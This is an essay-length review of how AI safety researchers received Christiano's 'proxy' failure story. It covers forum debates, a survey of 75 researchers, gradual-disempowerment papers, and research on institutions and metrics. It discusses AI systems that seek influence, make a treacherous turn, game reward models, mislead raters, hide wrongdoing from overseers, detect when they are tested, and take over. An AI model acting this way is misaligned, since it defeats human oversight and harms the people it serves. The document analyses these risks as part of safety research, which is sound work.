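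Another commenter, Donald Hobson, expected that AI systems trained by trial and error would be no more powerful than modern capitalism and no less aligned. He imagined traffic lights that learn to send people driving in circles, because moving cars don't count as a traffic jam, and a system that lowers the crime rate by making the forms for reporting a crime longer. He thought people would quickly realize what the system was doing, and that it would need many rounds of correction before it found a trick they couldn't see. In New York, though, the police department's internal checks did not stop the practice of making victims come to the station house, which is about as subtle as a longer form.

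LessWrong's members review each year's best posts a year later. In the review of posts from 2019, a member called niplav regretted that Christiano had not linked to earlier work, and could not tell whether the remark that nothing was novel referred to published texts or to ideas that circulated among Christiano's acquaintances. In niplav's view, the first part should have linked to Goodhart's law or explained how it differed from that law. But niplav found the first part more convincing than the second, because there were already so many cases of people pursuing a measure and getting a result nobody wanted.

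The influence-seeking story was also familiar, though none of the three readers who pointed this out treated it as a weakness. One commenter recognized it as a new framing of "daemons", the field's name for unwanted optimizers that arise inside a system during training. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to the forum, agreed and suggested that Christiano mention the connection. Daniel Kokotajlo matched the story step by step to the "treacherous turn" described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop.

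So familiarity alone can't have made the proxy story seem less important. More likely, readers knew the two halves from different fields. The influence-seeking story came out of AI research, so anyone who recognized it knew it was a problem for AI researchers. The proxy story resembled things that economists and sociologists study, so a reader could accept it without seeing any work for an alignment researcher to do. Mowshowitz's question about what to do next fits this explanation, but no one in the thread gave it as a reason for working on something else.

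### Five hundred gallons of vinegar

In late 2019 a forum member called Grue_Slinky gave three reasons for doubting that the proxy story was likely enough to worry about. The first was that people try a new tool on everything, notice where it fails, and rarely do much damage in the meantime. Grue_Slinky's historical example was the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to a large class of planning problems. Dantzig later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the program produced. The first diet called for 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

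One reply pointed out that Dantzig's program only recommended a diet, so he could see that it included vinegar before he drank any. A modern learning system has to act on the world to be useful, and its mistakes are harder to see. Another reply argued that the proxy story applies only once AI runs most of the economy, perhaps more than 90 percent, and that there is no real historical precedent for that.

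Another problem with the example is that Dantzig set the target, ate the resulting diet and could change the program whenever he liked. In most cases where bad proxies lasted for years, different people filled these three roles. A Soviet factory's customers did not set its plan, and the patients in England who went blind had no say over which appointments counted toward the target.

Grue_Slinky's second objection was that the failure should already be visible. Companies were using a lot of machine learning by the end of the 2010s, but Grue_Slinky saw no particular sign of the gradual failure that Christiano predicted. A few months earlier, Mowshowitz had seen it almost everywhere. People who replied to Grue_Slinky cited biased classifiers as evidence, since fairness is hard to measure, along with Russell's claim about social media. One of them wrote that if Russell was right, one of the first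 learning systems with any influence over the world had failed in this way almost immediately.

The third objection was that ease of measurement is only one of several things that limit machine learning. It also needs enormous amounts of data, for instance, and there are only a few hundred data points on the yearly growth of any country's economy. AI might therefore speed up the study of individual markets much more than the study of whole economies, and someone could write a story about what goes wrong as a result. When Grue_Slinky asked why the story singled out measurement, the reply was that the other limits would probably disappear as the technology improved, while this one was the most likely to remain. That was a reasonable bet, and the story's most thorough critic concentrated on it.

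### Ngo's critique

Ngo published his critique in early 2021. He first argued that the burden of proof lay with Christiano, who was predicting a catastrophe when the case for it consisted of half a blog post and Clarke's follow-up. He then gave two general reasons for doubt. The first was that new technologies usually do more good than harm. Google, for example, optimizes its search engine for easily measured numbers, and it still gives people far better access to information than they had before. The second was that people tend to stop uses of technology that hurt them, so a slow catastrophe of unprecedented size ought to attract an unprecedented effort to stop it.

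He then went through the story in four steps.

1. *The abuses.* Most of them would require general intelligence. A police system that hides its failures has to keep every survey and outside study from revealing them. A company can't easily train a system to commit extortion by trial and error if it has to wait months to learn whether a given attempt leads to an arrest. And an AI clever enough to plan such things should also be clever enough to learn a vaguely described goal. If it learned the wrong goal and then deceived people about it, that would be the influence-seeking story again.
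2. *Pressure inside a society.* Besides doubting that voters or politicians push institutions very hard, Ngo noted that the largest technology companies had hundreds of billions of dollars in reserve and so could afford not to chase every last bit of profit. Governments already regulated finance, health care and education heavily to prevent much smaller harms.
3. *Pressure from other countries.* He thought the United States did not seem very worried about falling behind China, and that military advantage would depend on a few technologies and not on reorganizing a whole society. Christiano replied that falling behind China was in fact high on the list of concerns in Washington.
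4. *A system too complex to fix.* An automated economy would be easier to monitor than today's, because planners could track many more quantities. And millions of machines with different simple goals would mostly cancel each other out instead of jointly resisting reform.

The first objection rested partly on a misreading. Ngo had taken the proxy story to be about narrow systems that don't plan, but Christiano said he had never meant to limit it that way. Ngo then added a note to his critique saying he no longer fully endorsed that section. Others had made the same mistake. It is easy to make because Christiano doesn't mention systems with a detailed understanding of the world until the second half of his essay.

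The remaining question was how training generalizes. Developers can reward a system for results they see within days or weeks, but they will want to use it for projects that last years. Ngo argued that the system can't simply carry its short-term goal over to the longer task, because reducing reported crime over ten minutes has almost nothing to do with reducing it over a year. He argued that training would more plausibly teach the system to follow instructions in general, which doesn't favor measurable goals.

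Christiano answered that the same training that could teach a system to be helpful could also teach it to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. The two goals produce nearly the same behavior during training, and when they differ, pursuing high ratings scores better. Testers can't tell which goal a system has learned, because both look good over any period they can check. He put the chance of getting something like real helpfulness, if developers tried hard, at no less than 25 to 50 percent and no more than 50 to 75 percent.

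Ngo ended the exchange much more sympathetic to the argument than when he began. By then the discussion had moved far from police departments and corporate lobbying. A precinct commander who keeps crime reports down knows that his superiors wanted less crime, and nobody has to work out whether the police academy taught him to want less crime or fewer reports.

Ngo compared Christiano to someone a few centuries ago warning that human muscle would lose out to machines. It did, and people were better off. Christiano replied that an engine is equally useful for any long-term purpose, while automated reasoning may be much easier to direct toward some purposes than others. If that is right, the reassuring precedents from the history of technology don't apply, but this doesn't show that the troubling ones from the history of management do. Ngo could reasonably ask for more evidence than either man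 had.

### Other reasons for doubt

Several researchers did not expect the situation described in the proxy story to last. Shulman thought it was unstable because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo manipulation, while people who had lost the power to undo manipulation would go on to lose nearly everything. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a widely read newsletter about the field, somewhat expected the problem to be solved by default. He thought the story assumed that human reasoning would stay as weak as it is now, even though people could use AI to improve it.

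Neither of them said that the story was too familiar to be interesting. Their optimism resembles the ordinary confidence that institutions notice their mistakes, but it relied on capable AI assistants, which no earlier institution had. A reader called SoerenMind objected that systems that are only somewhat aligned might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment. People would then need a way to check the solutions, which is the original difficulty.

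Researchers also complained that the essay was vague. When Ngo reread it in 2020, he found the influence-seeking story "all very vague", though people often take his comment to be about the proxy story. He couldn't tell what the failing systems were supposed to be doing, or whether they would need control of the military for the damage to be permanent, and he became less confident in the story. Clarke found the proxy story more "confusing and nebulous" than the influence-seeking one, and spent about 70 hours trying to clarify it.

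Readers also disagreed about how bad the outcome would be. Christiano had said that AI would probably still make people richer in absolute terms, but that their share of influence over the future would shrink. One person who replied to Grue_Slinky therefore imagined a world in which everyone alive leads a great life but humanity loses more than 99 percent of the future's potential value. This person described that picture to about six others interested in AI safety, and none of them shared it, having imagined a world worse to live in than ours.

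Vox published an article by Dylan Matthews, who seemed to have concluded that neither story in the essay involved machines taking over by force. Shulman thought the essay's wording was partly to blame, and wrote that AI systems would end up controlling the armies in both stories. Christiano agreed there had been a miscommunication about how things end. He thought developers in the proxy story could probably build systems that avoid killing people, and that everything would still look fine on video when the real trouble began. But he expected an AI takeover to follow soon afterward, perhaps within about a year.

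### A branch of something else

Late in 2021 a forum member challenged the idea that the proxy story was a separate danger, arguing that four of Clarke's five mechanisms for lock-in don't lead to permanent disaster from misaligned AI. The member accepted that short-term incentives and honest confusion are real obstacles, but saw no reason for them to get much worse over hundreds of years. Regulatory capture is a problem with the people who own the AI. Dependency explains why a society would keep using AI but not why it couldn't repair it, and YouTube had already changed an algorithm that began by maximizing clicks. The remaining mechanism is opposition from the AI systems themselves, which the field calls power-seeking.

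Christiano largely agreed. He considered catastrophic versions of the proxy story a form of "misaligned power-seeking", and thought power-seeking was the main way the problem would become permanent. Without it, the difficulty of pursuing hard-to-measure goals might keep AI from helping with things like better government. He called that a missed opportunity, in the same category as the failures of the education system, and did not count it as a threat to humanity's survival.

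This is the closest thing in the record to an answer from the author. In his later view, the part of the story that most resembles No Child Left Behind is about as dangerous as that law. The part that could end in catastrophe has no counterpart in schools or police departments. The Soviet case is consistent with this, since the other mechanisms preserved that system for decades but not permanently.

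A researcher who reasoned this way would have spent less time on the proxy story and more on power-seeking. An outside observer might have concluded that the story bored researchers because they had heard it before. The two explanations are hard to tell apart by looking at what researchers chose to study. Their writing supports the boredom explanation in only a few places, and Christiano's reclassification explains the rest at least as well.

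### When familiarity helped

A good deal of evidence also suggests that the story's resemblance to older critiques worked in its favor. LessWrong's editors chose the essay for their curated list, predicting that people would use it as a reference for quite a while. It eventually received 437 points, though the total doesn't show which half of the essay readers liked. When Shah nominated the essay in the review of 2019's posts, he singled out the influence-seeking story as a description of what he was trying to prevent.

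Clarke's three historical precedents made him more confident that the failure described in the proxy story could become permanent, although he said better information about how fast AI would develop could change his mind completely. Russell likewise argued that social media's present-day failure was reason to fear a larger one. Shah, responding to Clarke, particularly liked the comparison with the colonization of New Zealand, the least bureaucratic of Clarke's examples.

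Christiano continued to use human institutions to explain his views. On Daniel Filan's podcast, he said that thinking of a misaligned AI as a bad employee was "not that bad", and that he might disagree with some others who work on alignment about this. The AI case differed in scale, because he imagined ten bad employees for every human being, doing nearly all the work that matters. In his default picture of failure, a man is very rich on paper and gives orders to his subordinates, but nothing ever seems to happen, and he can never find out whom to hold responsible.

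An overview of the field said that some researchers took the proxy story very seriously. A reader replied in 2021 that the scenario looks more normal than a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, so anyone would find it more plausible out of a bias toward the normal. He said he tended to correct for this bias when he saw which scenarios people favored. But if similar failures have happened many times, people are right to find another one plausible, so his correction makes sense only if the scenario's resemblance to past failures is superficial.

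### What 75 researchers thought

The best measure of opinion is a survey that Clarke ran with Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett in August 2020, a month before he published his clarification of the proxy story. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety or governance, most of them at leading organizations in the field, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett 2021). They asked each to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable and permanent loss, and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause.

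| Scenario | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking story | Many AI systems learn to seek influence, then fail catastrophically |
| Proxy story | AI systems pursue easily measured goals, and people permanently lose some influence over the future |
| War | Developments in AI lead to a war between humans that would not otherwise have been catastrophic |
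| Misuse | Someone uses AI to cause the catastrophe deliberately |

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the averages were between 15 and 18 percent. "Other scenarios" got a median of 20 percent. So the researchers as a group considered the proxy story about as likely as either the influence-seeking story or the superintelligence scenario that had occupied the field for years.

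The medians agree, but individual answers varied widely. For each scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 percent or more, while nearly two thirds of respondents gave 10 percent or less to at least three scenarios. The typical respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Scott Alexander (2021) adds that the median respondent put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 percent. Multiplying that by the median for the proxy story gives a crude estimate of around 1 percent for the chance that the story comes true. Even in this group, a typical member thought this story, like every other on the list, probably wouldn't come true.

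Respondents did not rate the proxy story below the others, as we would expect if familiarity had led them to dismiss it. The survey's wording may even have lowered its rating, because respondents were told to exclude any case in which the superintelligence or influence-seeking scenario also occurred. Someone who believed, as Christiano later said he did, that power-seeking is what makes the failure permanent would have had to assign most of that probability elsewhere. On the other hand, losing "some influence" is a milder outcome than the alternatives, so it may have been easier to agree to.

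Respondents estimated how likely each scenario was, not whether it was new or worth working on, so the survey can't settle the matter. A researcher could give the proxy story a 12 percent probability and still think it was a problem for political scientists. Clarke and his colleagues did note that the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although respondents did not consider it more probable. Since entering the field, 69 percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for it.

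In his own summary, Alexander calls the proxy story "Goodharting ourselves to death", making the link to Goodhart's law that niplav had missed. He illustrates it with a robot policeman that cuts the crime rate by making crimes hard to report, and with a king whose courtiers keep telling him all is well while his kingdom falls apart. By 2021, at least one prominent writer thought the quickest way to explain the story was to call it Goodhart's law.

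### Gradual disempowerment

Several years later, Atoosa Kasirzadeh wrote in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that discussion of AI risk often neglected slow catastrophes. The paper contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an open takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken economic and political institutions until they pass a critical point.

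A year later, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also contrasted their argument with what they saw as the field's focus on deliberate misuse and sudden takeovers. Jan Kulveit had commented on Christiano's essay in 2019, offering reasons for "careful optimism". He suggested that human values might be complicated combinations of goals that are each easy to measure, in which case proxies might capture what people care about.

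In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues asked why economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well. Part of the reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. The larger part, they argue, is that these systems can't function without people. Workers receive around 60 percent of American national income and consumers do about 70 percent of the spending, so an economy that didn't serve them would have neither labor nor customers. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, those reasons to serve people disappear. This could happen even if nobody made a mistake or gave a machine the wrong target.

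In the proxy story, Christiano described what happens if people fail to make AI do what they intend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that success wouldn't be enough, because an AI that faithfully serves a company will help it replace its workers and lobby against anyone who objects. Companies, the state and the culture might otherwise restrain one another, but companies that grow rich this way can influence the other two. Kulveit and colleagues add that people might notice this and still be unable to coordinate to stop it, since those who hold out will lose to those who don't.

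The paper by Kulveit and colleagues also overlaps heavily with the earlier story. One of its six central claims is that where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. This is nearly the same as Christiano's claim that machine learning amplifies existing dynamics, though Kulveit and colleagues cite Russell's 2019 book for it. They cite Christiano's essay for a different point, that AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee it closely. They also cite a 2016 essay by Alexander for the idea that some AI systems might effectively own themselves.

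The paper is clearer than the essay on two questions that had confused readers. It separates "relative" disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable while their share of influence shrinks toward nothing, from "absolute" disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. The readers in 2020 had been picturing roughly these two worlds without realizing that they disagreed. Kulveit and colleagues also reply to those who see only current events in the story. They write that governments and economies have done terrible things to people before, but always depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. The strikes that Harrison says set off the Soviet collapse are a good example of this safeguard, which Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove.

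Shulman and Shah's 2019 objection applies with more force to "Gradual Disempowerment", which allows for AI that does what its users want. People with such AI advisers could ask them how to avoid losing control. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for this, with or without AI help. Mowshowitz found the paper easier to categorize than what he had read six years before. In February 2025 he wrote that gradual disempowerment was the baseline outcome if nothing more dramatic went wrong first, even if developers solved alignment, and that humanity would be unlikely to survive it for long.

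## What research on institutions could have added

Most people who debated the proxy story knew Goodhart's law, but few drew on research by the historians, accountants, lawyers and sociologists who had studied why institutions adopt metrics and what happens when those metrics fail. Some of that research would have changed the story, though some relies on features of human institutions that AI systems may not share.

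### Why institutions want numbers

In Christiano's account, measurable goals win because trial and error works on them. The historian Theodore Porter had argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials also turn to numbers when outsiders don't trust their judgment. His main example was the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defenses. From the 1930s it had to show Congress that the benefits of a flood-control project exceeded the costs. Railroads, power companies and rival agencies attacked its estimates, and it responded with ever more detailed rules for calculating them. French state engineers had plenty of mathematical training, but their standing was secure, so they could rely more on discretion.

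If Porter is right, a police department might adopt an AI system's scores mainly to avoid accusations of favoritism. The failure in the proxy story would then start in the institutions that people trust least, which may not be the ones where trial and error works best. It would also be harder to stop, because an official who learns that the score is misleading would still have to defend whatever replaces it, and critics had already objected to officials relying on their own judgment.

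Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described in *The Audit Society* (1997) how auditing spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors could seldom judge teaching or medicine directly, so they checked whether an organization had a system for checking itself. The committee that reviewed New York's crime figures in 2011 did something similar when it examined the police department's internal audits but not the complaints behind them. In the proxy story, people respond to early failures with more rules and oversight, which stop working once the system becomes too complex. Power's research suggests that oversight could fail much sooner, even if the AI were not very capable. Inspectors could approve companies' records of how they monitor their AI without anyone looking at what the AI was doing.

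The political scientist James Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments simplify society to understand it, then remake society to fit the simplification. German foresters in the late eighteenth century wanted to predict timber yields, so they counted wood and ignored everything else in the forest. Then they replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce. The first crop did very well, but later ones grew poorly because the foresters had cleared away much of what kept the soil healthy. The timber count described the new forest well, though it had described the old one badly. This is a harder case than most of those in Christiano's essay, because someone comparing the count with the forest would have found fewer and fewer discrepancies.

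Scott calls what governments want "legibility", and *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term to explain why proxies are so hard to avoid. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi paid residents for dead rats, and later for rat tails alone. Rats without tails soon appeared around the city, and some residents began breeding rats. The officials could not have kept a running count of live rats, and even such a count would not have shown them which residents to pay.

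AI might remove the first of those obstacles. If a system can read every patient's notes, there is less need to summarize a hospital's performance in a table of waiting times, which supports Ngo's view that an automated economy would be easier to monitor. But John and colleagues list two other reasons for using proxies. Nobody can foresee all the consequences of rewarding something, and anyone who has to choose consistently between options ends up ranking them on a single scale. More data does not remove the need for that ranking, and it improves foresight only up to a point.

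### Measures that are harder to game

Manheim's advice on designing measures includes keeping them secret, randomizing them, diversifying them, and deciding part of the measure after the fact. He developed this advice mainly for human organizations. Whether a technique also works on a trained model depends on why it works on people.

Employees can't game a measure they don't know about, but they can often work it out from who gets rewarded. Manheim therefore thinks secret measures work best when an organization uses them once and then changes them. Training rewards a model many times and adjusts it toward whatever scored well, so a measure used in training effectively doesn't stay secret. A test can stay secret if developers keep it out of training and don't keep revising the model until it passes. This takes discipline, because the way a test is used can change. England's phonics check began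 as a way to find young children who might struggle with reading, but it soon became a way to grade schools.

Developers can also hide information from the model instead of hiding the measure. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) mention a classification system that performed better on new kinds of data when its designers prevented it from using clues about where its training data came from.

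Randomization makes gaming less rewarding for people because they can't be sure what will count. Suppose honest work scores 0.6 on each of two tests, while a trick scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. If only the first test counts, the trick scores higher. If a coin toss decides which test counts, the trick averages 0.5 and honest work scores higher. But a developer who ran both tests every time and averaged the scores would get the same 0.5 and 0.6, so the benefit comes from having the second test, and the coin toss only avoids running both. A cautious employee might avoid the trick even if it averaged 0.65, because it sometimes scores zero, but training that maximizes the average score would favor it.

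An evaluator who settles a measure after the fact looks at the results, then sets some of the weights or throws out a measure that people have gamed. Manheim mainly worries that people will find this unfair or that evaluators will abuse their discretion. The worry about unfairness mostly disappears with a model, which has no grounds for complaint. Developers can read what a model did and mark down its tricks, but only the ones they notice. Training will then favor the others, as it does with an imperfect monitor.

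Diversification means using several measures, and Manheim warns that it fails if people can exploit them all in the same way. Testing more school subjects does nothing about pupils who cheat on tests. For a model, suppose a developer averages the scores of *k* reward models. Each has an error variance of 1, half of it from a source they all share, such as raters' weakness for confident answers, and half of it independent. The variance of the average error is

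0.5 + 0.5/*k*.

It is 0.625 with four reward models and 0.505 with a hundred. It never falls below 0.5, and training can still exploit the shared half.

Manheim also suggests settling for good enough instead of maximizing. This can backfire with people. When regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, and some crews may have ended up more tired than before. A more exact version of this rule can be written for machines. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, cite Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal for "quantilizers". A quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary actions that people consider safe, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from, say, the top 1 percent instead of taking the best.

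Suppose one ordinary action in a million is a disaster that gets the highest score. A maximizer will choose it every time. The quantilizer makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it is among ordinary actions, so the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000. This guarantee is weaker if disasters are more common among ordinary actions, and the developer gives up some performance. A company whose rivals maximize might not accept that loss, which brings back the competitive pressure in Christiano's story.

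### Contracts with gaps

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, published their paper almost a year before Christiano's essay. They compare a reward function with an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the worker gets for every possible action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons, so a badly specified reward is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

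Their main example is a worker who gets paid for each box she carries across a room. After she starts, someone puts a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase anyway. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. The worker knows her contract has implied terms. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel guilty.

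Adding a rule about vases to the robot's reward wouldn't help much. The boxes might contain equipment that injured patients need urgently, and then nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system has to be able to predict which actions a community would judge wrong in a given situation, and count that judgment against them. They consider this a separate research problem from learning what an individual prefers.

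The contract view would have shifted the emphasis of the proxy story. Christiano asks whether people can give machines the right target. On the contract view, people can never do this for machines or for human workers, so the outcome depends on whether something else fills the gaps in the target. A company that makes its money from extortion has a bad target, but it is also breaking the law. Christiano therefore has to explain why courts and public opinion no longer stop it. He partly does, since the citizens in his story gradually lose the ability to see what is happening.

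In contract theory, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole also distinguished *formal* authority, the right to decide, from *real* authority, the ability to get what one decides. Christiano's rich man, whose orders never seem to have any effect, has only formal authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, bosses face a trade-off, because knowing enough to overrule a subordinate gives the subordinate less reason to find things out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that people who oversee AI may face the same trade-off, and that a strategic AI system would have to decide what information to share with someone who could switch it off.

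They also apply the multitask model of teachers' pay to machines. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but can only unreliably reward consideration for other drivers. It may then be best to reward speed less than the designer could, so that the reward for consideration still has some influence.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main proposal is open to an obvious objection, which is that predicted disapproval is itself a proxy. A system can avoid disapproval by behaving well or by keeping people from finding out. They have a partial answer, because they want machines to imitate guilt, which people can feel even when nobody is watching. But developers would have to train that response on human judgments, and a system can mislead the people who make them. The proposal is therefore more promising for harms that are easy to see, such as a broken vase, than for harms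 that are concealed, such as fraud. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) takes up the comparison with contracts and traces incomplete rewards to designers' errors, engineering costs and sources of value that are hard to measure. A measure of public disapproval would be incomplete for the same reasons.

### People who fight back

The proxy story includes very little successful resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doesn't discuss Christiano's essay but makes a similar complaint about two later accounts of gradual catastrophe, by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh. He argues that every feedback loop in both accounts makes matters worse. For example, companies that replace workers grow richer and lobby for rules that let them replace more. Neither account includes much about loops in which the harm provokes opposition, which then slows the harm.

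Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm laborers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's government controls both companies and public debate. The "global and permanent" loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have to happen under all of these systems.

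He adds that people can react to a technology before it arrives. He calls it a "social singularity" when the expectation of superhuman AI becomes strong enough to redirect its development. A prediction of disaster could then frighten people into preventing it.

The complaint is fair, but its examples are weaker than the argument. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt. They think AI could help a government predict and suppress unrest, which is a reason to leave successful revolts out of the story, though perhaps not a sufficient one.

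In the proxy story, a backlash might miss the real failure, because people rebel against harms they can see, such as losing their jobs, and not against a satisfaction survey that has stopped measuring satisfaction. The American school law No Child Left Behind fits this pattern, since its impossible deadline did more to bring it down than the inflated scores did. Jedlička himself notes that the consequences of layoffs may depend less on whether AI caused them than on whether the public blames AI. A backlash could therefore stop a system that was working well and spare one that was failing unnoticed. It would still be a brake, and Christiano's essay would have been more convincing if it had explained why such brakes fail.

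### Attempts to connect the fields

A few researchers did bring the older work into the study of AI. Thomas and Uminsky, writing a year after Christiano's essay, used Bevan and Hood's research on English hospitals to argue that gaming is almost inevitable when a measure has too much power. They also described a study in which a model used medical records to predict strokes. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were strong predictors, though none of them causes strokes. The records showed only which patients had received a diagnosis, so the model had largely learned to identify people who go to the doctor.

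Their remedies, which come from management and user research, are to use several measures instead of one, collect accounts from people who have experienced the system, and give a say to those it affects most. The law firm Clifford Chance, for example, stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring and the quality of work. These remedies are sensible for the early part of the proxy story, when people can still tell an interviewer what is wrong, but they would help much less later, when the same people believe that all is well.

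In *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, John and colleagues use the term "proxy failure" for what they argue is a single phenomenon described by economists, biologists and AI researchers. Someone with a goal rewards or selects others by an imperfect measure, and they can raise the measure in many ways that don't serve the goal. This can happen without anyone intending it, as it does among marsupials that give birth to more young than they have teats. In one case, 18 newborn opossums raced for 13 teats. The race favors strong forearms, so a weaker infant that has put its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier one.

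The article's most useful point for the proxy story is that a measure can drift only so far from its goal if whoever set it also has to compete to survive. A company that pays its staff for the wrong things loses money and may go bankrupt, whereas a government office can do the same for decades. Ngo had made a similar point about organizations that depend on reality. But John and colleagues add that profit is also a proxy, for what society wants, and that it fails when, for example, a company pollutes. The risk of bankruptcy therefore protects a company's owners from bad internal measures but doesn't protect the public from a company that profits by manipulating customers, as the companies in Christiano's story do.

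The journal published about twenty commentaries with the article. One objected that the race among newborn marsupials isn't a failure. Another argued that mental shortcuts also rely on proxies but don't break down in the same way, perhaps because the part of the mind that sets the goal and the part that acts on it serve the same interests. If that is right, using a proxy is safe when interests coincide, and the old problem of gaming becomes one of aligning interests. A third argued that the article had understated the problem in universities, where institutions push one another's measures further from their goals and outsiders profit from the result.

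Kulveit and colleagues drew on a different part of social science. They cite research on why governments came to serve their citizens, on states that depend on oil revenue, and on the discretion of officials who deal with the public. They don't cite Goodhart, Campbell, Porter, Power or Scott. This suits their argument, which doesn't require anyone to choose a bad measure, but it also means that the best-known account of slow catastrophe since Christiano's contains little about how institutions come to misread their own figures.

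### Is a model easier to inspect than a person?

Lessons from institutions may not carry over to AI. Clarke raised two differences between institutions and AI systems in his 2020 clarification of the proxy story. Human institutions have corrective mechanisms, such as constitutional checks and balances and common sense, which AI systems that pursue measurable goals may not have. People can also investigate an institution and find out who tampered with the figures, as eventually happened with CompStat. Machine learning systems are hard to interpret, so tampering might go unnoticed.

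Rohin Shah replied that machine learning systems are "way more interpretable than humans". He argued that if AI replaces people one at a time, an institution should be about as easy to understand as before. A single system that replaced an entire institution would probably be harder to understand. But Shah thought that by then it would be too late to do anything about the future anyway.

A commenter called Ofer disagreed even about replacing one person. Ofer argued that it is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, because people can ask the editor or the editor's colleagues. Ofer also imagined a chief executive's AI adviser dealing with a regulator's AI adviser in ways nobody could follow. Shah thought this unlikely because developers would probably train such systems to communicate in ordinary language.

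Clarke granted that he had been picturing AI replacing whole institutions, while Christiano's story was closer to AI replacing individuals. But he doubted the institutions would keep their old structure. People work their way up as they gain skill and trust, whereas an AI chief executive could copy itself into the intern's job. If the most efficient arrangement of AI workers looks nothing like a human office, competition might push companies toward one that is much harder to understand. Shah agreed, and said his own argument for expecting roughly today's level of openness was not particularly strong.

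The New York case suggests that both men were comparing the wrong things. The evidence against the police came from an officer with a hidden recorder, retired colleagues and hospital records, not from looking inside a commander's head. Institutions are open to inspection largely because the people in them have different loyalties and some of them talk. A thousand copies of one model might include none that would talk, although if the model is disposed to report wrongdoing, every copy may do so.

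An auditor can also test a model in a way that wouldn't be possible with a police department. The auditor could give the model the same burglary report a hundred times, mention a monthly crime target in half of the prompts, and see whether the classification changes. This advantage holds only if the model can't detect that it is being tested.

### Institutions that needed people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people largely because they need people, which gives a deeper reason why the past may be a poor guide. States that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers to carry out orders, and they can refuse.

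The nearest thing to a test is the "rentier state", a country that lives mainly on income from oil or something similar. Its government depends less on taxpayers, can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and tends to be less responsive to everyone else. The comparison is suggestive, but such countries differ from others in many ways besides their income. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions built before such income arrives may survive it. But Norway's government still needs people to staff it, unlike the government of a fully automated state.

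If this argument is right, the record of metric-driven institutions is more reassuring than it should be. Much of what limited the damage in the earlier cases came from people the system needed, such as the Soviet workers whose absences managers overlooked. Clarke similarly wrote that in the proxy story, most people would for the first time not be needed to run the economy. Farming and industry made old skills obsolete but still required human labor at most stages.

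The argument also weakens Jedlička's best examples. Hollywood's writers could bargain over AI because the studios still needed their scripts. Workers who are no longer needed can't exert pressure by striking. This makes Jedlička's point about anticipation more important than his point about revolt, because people have the most power to resist before machines can replace them, though at that stage the harm is still mostly a forecast.
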